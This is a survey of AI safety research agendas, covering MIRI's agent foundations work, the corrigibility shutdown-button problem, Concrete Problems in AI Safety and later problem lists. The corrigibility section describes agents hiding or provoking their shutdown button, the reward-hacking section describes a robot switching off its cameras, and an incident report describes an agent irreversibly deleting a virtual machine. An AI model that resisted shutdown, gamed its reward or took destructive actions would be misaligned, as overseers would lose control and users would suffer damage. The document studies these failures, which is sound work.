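The topic of realistic world-models begins with an idealised predictor that Ray Solomonoff defined in 1964. In each turn it receives one bit, a 0 or a 1, from an unknown environment and has to predict the next. It considers every computer program that could be producing the bits, discards those that have already been wrong, and favours short programs over long ones. A program of ℓ bits starts with the weight

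2^(−ℓ)

so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent, AIXI, which also acts and tries to maximise a reward.

Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are both separate from the world they reason about and only exchange bits with it. A real machine is part of its world and much smaller than it. Its hypotheses have to describe worlds that contain the machine itself, and nobody had formally stated the prediction problem for such a machine. Soares and Fallenstein call this open problem naturalized induction.

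AIXI is also open to reward hacking, because its reward arrives as an input that a very capable version could take control of. Its designers would rather give it a goal about the world, such as making as much diamond as possible. They could define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but if the system later starts to model the world in terms of quantum physics, its model may no longer contain "atoms" to count. The problem of specifying which patterns in the new model are diamond is called ontology identification.

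Decision theory requires an agent to work out what would happen after each available action and pick the best. This is hard to define for a deterministic program, which will take only one action, because considering any other means supposing that the program computes something it doesn't. The problem arises when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, so defecting gains a point whatever the copy does. Both programs therefore defect and get 1. But identical programs make identical moves, so if one cooperated, the other would too, and each would get 2.

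The right choice is less clear when the other program is a near-copy. If it matches in only 98% of cases, cooperating still has the higher average payoff, 1.96 against 1.04. But there was no general rule for when one program's choice should count as determining another's, for example when the two are written in different programming languages.

Logical uncertainty concerns a gap in probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The definition of π determines its trillionth decimal digit, so the theory does not allow uncertainty about that digit, even for someone who has not computed it. Any real machine faces this kind of uncertainty when it predicts what a piece of software will do. Soares and Fallenstein asked for probabilities consistent with the logic a reasoner has worked out so far, and for sensible initial probabilities before it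 has worked out anything. Hutter and others had defined attractive initial probabilities, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could even approximate them.

### Why a system can't trust its successor's proofs

Vingean reflection is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict someone smarter than oneself. A system that designs a smarter successor can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. So it has to trust the successor on general grounds. MIRI's *New report* (2015) recommends studying agents that reason by formal proof. Real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone, but MIRI considered proof-based agents the best formal model available.

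*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* illustrates the difficulty with an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which takes an action only if it can show that the consequences are good. Say that it works in a formal system T, such as ordinary arithmetic with its axioms. It is considering whether to build Deep Thought 2.0, which will follow the same rule but find proofs faster. Write □A for "T contains a proof of A". Deep Thought 1.0 knows that if its successor takes an action, then □(the action is safe). It would like to conclude that the action is safe, and for that it needs the principle

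□A → A

or "if T proves A, then A is true". People who trust T apply this principle without noticing. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □A → A for some statement A, then T also proves A itself. If T could prove the principle for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including "2 + 2 = 5" and "this dangerous action is safe".

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which Gödel had shown how to construct. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A is true", or □L → A. Assume that T proves □A → A. Then T can reason as follows:

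1. If there is a proof of L, there is also a proof that this proof exists, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. A proof of L is a proof of □L → A. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of A. So □L → □A.
3. By the assumption, □A → A. So □L → A.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together prove A.

So Deep Thought 1.0 can never establish in T that its successor's proofs in T are generally reliable. It could use a stronger system and give the successor a weaker one, because strong systems can prove that weaker ones are reliable. But then each generation reasons in a weaker system than the last, and after finitely many generations the system cannot be weakened any further.

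A reader of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* asked why it isn't enough to prove "if my own reasoning is reliable, then so is my successor's". If the system then adopts its own reliability as an axiom, it becomes inconsistent. Acting on the conditional proof without adopting the axiom seems to avoid the contradiction, but it still doesn't allow a successor with stronger methods of proof.

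Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had found a partial workaround in 2013. They added an unknown number k to the language. If k is positive, a system may accept what its successor proves, after replacing k with k − 1. The system can't prove that k is positive, which blocks the contradiction, but its designers can assume that k is as large as they like. The device works in theory, but it is unclear what k would mean to an agent that reasoned this way. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a related device into a theorem prover, software that checks proofs, so that a system could repeatedly replace itself while keeping some safety property. This was the closest the agenda came to working code. In replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, MIRI said the follow-on project was going slowly because of rough edges in the software.

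Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and it plays against a copy of itself. Each copy's choice then depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let A be the statement "both cooperate". If a proof of A exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so □A → A holds. By Löb's theorem A is then provable, and both cooperate. No opponent can exploit such a program, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will too.

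Critics doubt that the obstacle matters outside formal logic. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that it disappears if an agent may hold beliefs about its logic that it can't prove within that logic. People do roughly this, but it remains unclear which unproved beliefs would be safe to give a machine. Engineers have meanwhile gone ahead without proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that rewrite their own code and favour the changes that score best on programming tests. The researchers found that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how well it will go on to improve itself, so the question of when to trust a successor remains even when tests replace proofs.

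### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Under error tolerance, Soares and Fallenstein focus mainly on corrigibility, which means accepting corrections, new goals and shutdown. They also ask how to make an agent keep its impact on the world low, which is hard to define because the agent's own memory is a physical part of that world.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduce the problem to a button. Their agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and it chooses whatever maximises its expected score. For almost any such function the agent will score higher if it keeps running. A simple machine will still stop when someone presses the button. The difficulty begins when a machine is capable enough to disable the button, talk people out of pressing it or build helpers that have no button. Soares and colleagues look for a utility function under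 which the agent

- shuts down when someone presses the button
- has no incentive to prevent the press
- has no incentive to cause the press
- builds other agents only if they obey the button too
- otherwise pursues its normal goal

The obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed score, c, for shutting down after a press. Illustrative numbers show why c is hard to choose:

| Action | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score, c = 0 | Expected score, c = 20 | Expected score, c = 10 |
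|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Hide the button | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

If c is too low, the agent hides the button, and if c is too high, it tries to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent does its normal work only when c is close to the score it expects if it keeps running, and that expected score keeps changing. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from being switched off.

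Stuart Armstrong of FHI therefore proposed utility indifference, which adjusts the score automatically. Let U_N be the score for the normal goal and U_S the score for shutting down properly. After a press, an agent that took action a receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. The correction makes the two cases worth the same, so the agent won't give up any value to move from one to the other. It shuts down when told to, and until then it plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

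That way of planning causes two failures. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score given no press would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. In the second failure, an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

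The other failure concerns systems the agent creates to help it. If the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't make even the small effort needed for the machinery to obey the shutdown button, because it expects nobody to press the button.

Soares and colleagues also reject two simpler remedies, penalising deception and making the agent uncertain about its goal. Under a penalty, an agent that still had a reason to deceive would look for tricks that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare this remedy to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. Uncertainty about the goal would not be enough either. An agent programmed to learn what gives people the most inner satisfaction would be willing to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

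*Corrigibility* (2015) left "wide-open" the problem of designing an agent that shuts down safely when its shutdown button is pressed. Later work has partly solved the problem and partly weakened its requirements. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference works under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the agent can still obey regardless of its earlier actions, which is false if it has built helpers without shutdown buttons. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that has four of the five properties listed in the 2015 paper, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns building other agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires the agent to respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, and allows it to encourage a shutdown if its own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

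### Specifying what people value

Even a reliable and corrigible agent needs a good goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligence that kidnaps people to experiment on because its task is to cure cancer. It might do this while understanding that nobody wanted it to, just as people use contraceptives while knowing that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. So a system that understands its designers' intentions must also have a reason to follow them.

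Since nobody can write out human values in full, the system would have to learn them from examples. Soares and Fallenstein warn that examples leave gaps. A system shown many happy people labelled "good" might infer that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build cheerful mannequins. They suggest designing systems that identify what the examples leave undecided and ask about it. They also want the system to model the people it serves as part of the physical world, and to extract their preferences from that model. They leave it mostly to philosophers to work out what to do when people are unsure what is right.

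### Four filters for choosing problems

Soares and Fallenstein explain their selection with four tests. A problem should be

- tractable: concrete enough for researchers to make progress now
- uncrowded: neglected by others and unlikely to be solved in the normal course of AI research
- focused: useful for aligned systems in particular and not just for capable ones
- unsafe to delegate: something people shouldn't leave to an early AI system

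They describe program verification as crucial for reliable software and leave it out mainly because so many people already work on it. Corrigibility passes more easily:

| Filter | Program verification | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Yes, since it already works for some software | In part: the button problem is precise, but a full solution may not exist |
| Uncrowded | No, it has a large research community | Yes, in 2014 |
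| Focused | No, it helps with any software that must not fail | Yes, it matters mainly for systems able to resist correction |
| Unsafe to delegate | Only in part: a simple program can check a machine's proof, but people must choose what to prove | Yes, a system with a reason to deceive can't safely design its own correction |

Russell and colleagues kept verification because they were listing what the whole field should do. Soares and Fallenstein asked the narrower question of what a few extra researchers should work on. Excluding topics that already have many researchers only makes sense for that question, and a topic that once qualified can be excluded later if enough people take it up.

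Two of the problems on MIRI's list, decision theory and logical uncertainty, arguably fail its own test for focus. MIRI acknowledges that some people see them as general AI theory, and that progress on them might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. It replies that a capable system could be built without this theory, but an aligned one probably could not. This is the agenda's central claim, so the test will not reassure readers who doubt the agenda.

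The test for delegation rests on the sound principle that people should know what they are asking for. People who understood probability theory could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal reasoning, while people without it could only ask for "good ways" to revise beliefs and would struggle to judge the answer. AI companies later planned to delegate much of alignment research, which the test was meant to rule out.

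### Logical induction and a second agenda

The agenda's best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in September 2016 as an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. They model a reasoner as a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, and an algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for digit after digit, a trader could keep selling and profit without limit, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digits.

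The algorithm is far too slow to use. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, agrees that machine-learning researchers have no use for it and says it isn't meant to be useful to them. It provides a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. He calls this kind of progress "deconfusion", which he defines as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

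By then MIRI had also added a second agenda, in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and resembled the learning systems of the day. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set it out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in July 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the institute planned to spend about half its time on each agenda. Three of the eight new topics are about keeping people involved in a system's decisions, by getting it to notice ambiguous cases, imitate people, and act in ways an overseer can assess. The other five are meant to make autonomous systems safer, for example by designing "mild" optimisers that stop once they have done a task reasonably well.

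The example given for conservative concepts is a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts would assume they aren't, because it is safer to recognise too few foods than too many.

This agenda was much closer to mainstream research, but it didn't last. Taylor and LaVictoire left MIRI in 2017, and the following year Soares described the institute's work as agent foundations plus a set of new directions. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) regrouped the institute's problems around agents that are part of their environment, placing logical uncertainty, naturalized induction and the diamond problem under the heading "embedded world-models".

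### Dewey's objections

The most careful outside criticism came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities linked to the Puerto Rico conference and then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He addressed the four reliability topics, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this work, but found none that persuaded them. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he thought the research, once mature, had only about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

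Dewey doubted that the results would apply to real AI systems. He knew of no case where a complete theoretical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in one. AIXI, the obvious candidate, had at most inspired a few researchers. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review five MIRI papers, and they found some of the work impressive but thought it had little potential to reduce the risks. Dewey treated the lack of support as evidence against the work but not proof, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up.

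These two doubts brought his estimate down to about 20%. He halved it because he saw a better alternative in training systems on human reasoning and feedback. Paul Christiano, whose writing he drew on, argued that such a system wouldn't need a perfect grasp of human values. With even a rough one, it would avoid killing or manipulating its users and would ask when in doubt, and people could then correct the remaining errors.

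Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory had repeatedly proved useful. He also thought a seriously flawed system would most likely fail to work or be misaligned in an obvious way, and denied that he expected any small bug to cause a catastrophe. He worried instead about early design choices that are hard to undo, like the early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

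Dewey then asked which failures the research would prevent. MIRI answered that it had many foreseeable kinds of failure in mind, and that each research topic should help with many of them. That may well be true of basic science, but it makes the programme hard to judge from outside, because no particular failure in a real system would count for or against it.

Events have so far supported Dewey's doubts about whether the results would apply. It is less clear that human feedback leaves as little need for theory as he expected. He still wanted MIRI to continue, because few others would do this work and he wanted enough of it done for people to find out if he was wrong.

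### Unpublished research and its failure

*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced that MIRI was starting new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. A year later, Soares described the new directions only in outline. MIRI was looking for a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small adjustments. It wanted the new systems to be transparent from the start. Engineers were writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test the ideas.

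Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, because some deep ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Publishing an idea like interval arithmetic, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, would be harmless, but probability theory helped bring about modern machine learning. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

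Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including fewer recruits, less outside criticism and donors who couldn't see what they were paying for. MIRI had published its 2014 agenda to attract people to its problems. Outsiders could now join its most important work only by taking a job there, and that work was no longer a research agenda in the ordinary sense.

The new directions lasted about three years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders can't tell either, since the details remained private. Money was not the obvious constraint, as the institute spent just over $7.4 million that year, up from about $1 million a year in the mid-2010s.

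This failure concerned MIRI's private research, while its work on agent foundations continued in public. MIRI named two new frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one.

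### From research to public argument

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI now thought research in the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research and work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In 2025 it published a governance agenda.

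Many readers of the announcement welcomed the change, but one objected that MIRI would probably win little political influence while discouraging people from technical work. Another wondered whether staff hired for technical knowledge could do a job that needs such different skills.

The mathematical work continues on a small scale. The 2025 and 2026 papers on shutdown address the corrigibility problem, and *Seeking Collaborators* invites people to work on "tiling agents", systems that can safely approve successors like themselves. One reader replied that the Löb obstacle matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence but makes the research considerably harder. The reader would rather assume that the system's basic learning method stays fixed and try to show that a very capable AI can be safe under that assumption.

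## Safety restated as machine-learning problems

In June 2016 six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It describes five problems that people could study in the systems they already had, whereas MIRI wanted theory before practice. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new research lab. They had ties to the people who worried about superintelligence. Christiano had a grant from FLI, and the six thank Daniel Dewey for discussions.

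Their subject is accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or some other mistake in building the system. They say very little about superintelligence, and argue that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper on Google's research blog and called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

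Amodei explained the choice in an interview that August (Conn (2016), in *Transcript*). His worry came from working on speech recognition, where systems that nearly matched people on clear American speech did terribly with accents or background noise. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking, but thought the dangers they described were mostly the same five problems in a far more powerful system. He called his disagreement with them "tactical". He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which researchers guess at a failure, test for it and revise the guess. The approach also won over people who had not been persuaded by the earlier agendas. Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions".

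### Where an accident starts

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the point at which something went wrong:

- The objective is wrong. This leads to harmful side effects and to reward hacking.
- The objective is right, but checking it is too expensive to do often. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the system learns badly or from the wrong data. This leads to dangerous exploration and to mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings, which they call distributional shift.

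Wrong objectives are roughly what Russell and colleagues had called failures of validity. The other two sources are more specific to machine learning, because they concern what a system learns from limited data and feedback.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that all five problems would grow because more systems were learning by trial and error, in more complicated environments and with less supervision. A system that runs a factory can do damage before anyone steps in, whereas a speech recogniser can only produce a bad transcript. The paper illustrates each problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

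### Side effects, in numbers

The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer could subtract points for broken vases, but can't list everything else in the building that the robot shouldn't damage. One proposed method is therefore a general penalty on changing the environment, which machine-learning researchers call an impact regularizer. The proposed experiment uses a toy world in which an agent has to move a block with many vases in the way. The arrangement changes each time so that the agent can't memorise where the vases are.

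Researchers at DeepMind built a similar test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent on a small grid has to reach a goal, and a box blocks the direct route. If the agent goes straight ahead, it pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. If it makes a detour, it pushes the box sideways, and can push it back later. Researchers still use the test, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores as 45 for the direct route and 43 for the detour. The table adds two possible penalties:

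| Route | Reward for the task alone | With a penalty of 10 for a box stuck in a corner | With a penalty of 10 for losing the way back to the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, box ends in the corner | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Detour, box stays movable | 43 | 43 | 33 |

Without a penalty, the agent traps the box in a corner to gain two points. The corner penalty prevents this, as would any corner penalty above two points. But it works only because the designer already knew that corners were a problem, just as a designer would need to know about the vase in advance to penalise breaking it.

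The other penalty fails, although it sounds just as sensible and is more general, since it isn't defined in terms of boxes or corners. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that the agent can push the box back after the detour, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and can't return to its starting position. Both routes therefore incur the penalty, and the direct one stays two points ahead. A larger penalty doesn't make the detour the better route, and a large enough one makes it best for the agent to leave the box alone and never reach the goal.

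*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) lists three faults that side-effect penalties can have. One is the failure to distinguish small damage from large. Another is interference. If the agent loses points for any difference from the starting state, it has a reason to stop people from changing things too. In a simulated sushi restaurant, for example, it might keep the dishes from moving along the conveyor belt.

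The obvious fix is to compare the world with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing. This can cause offsetting, where the agent undoes what it achieved. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase could then put the vase back in danger, because the vase would have been in danger without the robot. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Amodei and colleagues had noted that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop.

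They also considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings, whether or not it uses that influence. A standard measure of influence counts the outcomes the agent can choose between. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for a single bit, since the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised this way might also break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

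Better penalties existed by 2019, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder set of test worlds, still called side effects "a large and unsolved problem". The problem remains unsolved for systems that look nothing like the cleaning robot. In the tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine on a cloud service. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines failures of coding assistants that users reported on GitHub, and finds data loss in 31% of them. Because this figure covers only reported failures, it doesn't show how often assistants destroy data in normal use. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", where an agent does what the user asked but causes damage along the way. Users may not notice the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

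### The other four problems

In one example of reward hacking, the cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it switches off its cameras. In a subtler case, the designer rewards the robot for using bleach because more cleaning uses more bleach, and the robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggest trip wires, deliberate loopholes that a well-behaved system would leave alone. If the system uses one, its operators stop it. They also propose experiments in simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perceptions, to see which training methods produce agents that pursue the real goal anyway.

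Scalable oversight concerns how the robot decides what to throw away. It should treat a sweet wrapper differently from a phone, and it could always get this right by asking, but asking every few minutes would make it impractical. One method is to show the agent its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, so that it has to learn which easier-to-obtain signals predict the reward on the rest. It might find that a person's quick answer to "Is the room clean?" predicts their detailed verdict, and later that visible dirt predicts the quick answer. As a first experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests using a standard exercise, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, to test whether the program still learns nearly as fast when it sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts.

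Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing a disaster. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. People avoid many such mistakes with very little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. One method is to let a system explore freely only where it can recover from its worst possible action, as a small drone can when it is high above the ground. The proposed experiment would test agents in toy worlds with very different traps that a careful agent could predict but a careless one would fall into.

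Distributional shift affects a robot that learned its trade in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. If its designers know how the two places differ, they can give each training example x the weight

w(x) = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is how common such examples were in training and p\* is how common they will be in use. Say that 90% of the training examples come from factories and 10% from offices, while the robot will spend 90% of its time in offices. Each office example then counts nine times and each factory example one-ninth. The method breaks down if the training data include no offices at all, because the formula then divides by zero. It also assumes that the right response to a given input is the same in both places, which the designers can't check without labelled data from the new one. The system should therefore at least notice when it is out of its depth. The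 proposed experiment is to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and see whether its confidence falls as it should on noisy or accented speech.

### Experiments first or theory first

Amodei and colleagues say they wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to leading systems, though they don't set out formal criteria. These aims led them to include safe exploration, which MIRI's filters would have excluded because so many people already worked on it.

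Both agendas cite the circuit that evolved into a radio. Soares and Fallenstein took it as a warning against relying on tests. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many cases of reward hacking, and hoped to find their common causes by reproducing them under controlled conditions.

The great advantage of experiments is that they can quickly prove researchers wrong. The penalty for irreversible actions, for example, seems sound in theory but fails on a six-by-six grid. MIRI's theoretical work had no comparable check. But experiments can only reveal failures that existing systems are capable of. Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable agent could "see through" a trip wire and cause harm elsewhere. No system in 2016 could have recognised a trip wire, so nobody could test this, though theorists could at least think about it.

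It makes sense to start with problems that researchers can test on present systems, particularly for a field that needed to attract machine-learning researchers. But whether a problem can be tested now is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and researchers can easily confuse the two once their field has many experiments to publish.

### Real accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five headings with real failures. For safe exploration, they chose cars that companies were in effect testing on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software failed to identify her, and the person at the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber managers could review drivers' behaviour to guard against such lapses, but they "rarely did so", and federal investigators blamed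 the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. For side effects, Raji and Dobbe describe how Netflix exposed private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They doubt that the company would have compromised without a lawsuit.

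They conclude that such failures result mostly from how people and organisations use a system, and seldom from a technical malfunction alone. They want researchers to start from real cases, study ordinary engineering mistakes and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

Some of this criticism objects to a scope that Amodei and colleagues chose openly, since they list privacy, fairness, security, misuse and policy as urgent neighbouring subjects. The Netflix case also fits badly under side effects, because the company, not a learning system, released the records. The technology did fail in both car crashes. Tesla's system could not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. A car that could detect when its predictions were uncertain, the subject of the speech experiment, might have slowed down or warned the driver in time.

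The point about oversight is harder to answer, because research on scalable oversight assumes that overseers lack time or knowledge. Uber's managers had an easy way to check and didn't use it, so a better method would not have helped. In 2026, the scientists in Singapore came to a similar view of many recent incidents. The definition of an accident is also narrow, because it compares the result with what the designer had in mind. A harm that a company foresees and accepts doesn't count. Dobbe (2025) renewed the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

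### How later lists changed the headings

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) tried to address many of the problems with a single method. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns what the user wants from this feedback, and the agent trains on the model's scores. Side effects then need no separate penalty, because a model that has learned what the user wants will already give breaking a vase a low score. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, argue that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible, because the function could reward only that behaviour. Most of the new problems they list concern whether a model can learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback. They leave out questions about whose preferences the system should learn, "despite their obvious importance".

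Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the six authors from 2016, returned to the subject with Hendrycks and Carlini in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Its four headings are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the surroundings in which AI operates, for instance against cyberattacks. The main list now includes deliberate attacks, which were treated as a neighbouring subject in 2016. Monitoring is included partly because large models had begun to surprise their makers. In 2016 designers usually knew what a system was capable of, even if they could not always predict its behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3, however, became able to do arithmetic as it was made larger, although nobody had specifically trained it to.

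*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models raise problems which the earlier lists don't cover. It names 18 challenges and more than 200 questions, each about enough work for a doctoral thesis. Many of the headings are specific to language models, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The paper deliberately leaves out agent foundations and provably safe systems.

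| 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Left to the learned reward | Unintended consequences, under alignment | Agents that act on vague instructions |
| Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Proxy gaming, under alignment | Undesirable behaviour in goal-directed agents |
| Scalable oversight | Amount of feedback, and AI help for the person judging | No heading | Scalable oversight, under evaluation |
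| Safe exploration | Unacceptable outcomes | No heading | No heading |
| Distributional shift | Feedback distribution | Robustness to rare events | Fine-tuning that generalises unpredictably |

Safe exploration probably faded because it concerned robots and game-playing agents that learn by trial and error, while language models learn mostly from existing text. In 2016 it had more published research than the other problems, so the amount of research was a poor guide to which topics would last.

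The 2024 list partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's criticism. Five of its 18 challenges concern society, including whose values a model should reflect and how AI will affect jobs. Anwar and colleagues admit that putting these in a separate part understates how closely they are connected to the technical challenges. In 2016, policy was a single line among the related subjects. The 2024 list has 34 policy questions, including whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress.

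## Governance agendas and the questions they opened

The agendas of 2015 contained very little about governments. Russell and colleagues asked, in general terms, which policies researchers should study and how to judge them. They gave six criteria for judging policies, including checkable compliance and adaptability, but did not say which policies to study. Almost the only institutions they suggested were expert panels to advise governments and the federal robotics commission proposed by the lawyer Ryan Calo.

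*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* went only a little further, distinguishing between global, national and organisational policies, and between binding rules and voluntary guidelines. It suggested that a policy was more likely to be adopted if it benefited the people whose support it needed. It also credited good policy, including the rules biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975, with helping to prevent global disasters from nuclear technology and biotechnology, but it did not propose an equivalent policy for AI.

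### Why technical solutions might not be enough

Researchers at FHI already had an argument that governance needed its own research. A safe design only helps if developers use it, and developers in a race may not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this as a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

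A simplified version with two equally capable teams shows the problem. Suppose each can be careful, with a 90% chance that its AI works, or hasty, with a 60% chance. A hasty team always beats a careful one, and two teams that make the same choice each win half the time. If e is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, a team can expect these payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
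|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.45 | 0 |
| Hasty | 0.60 | 0.30 |

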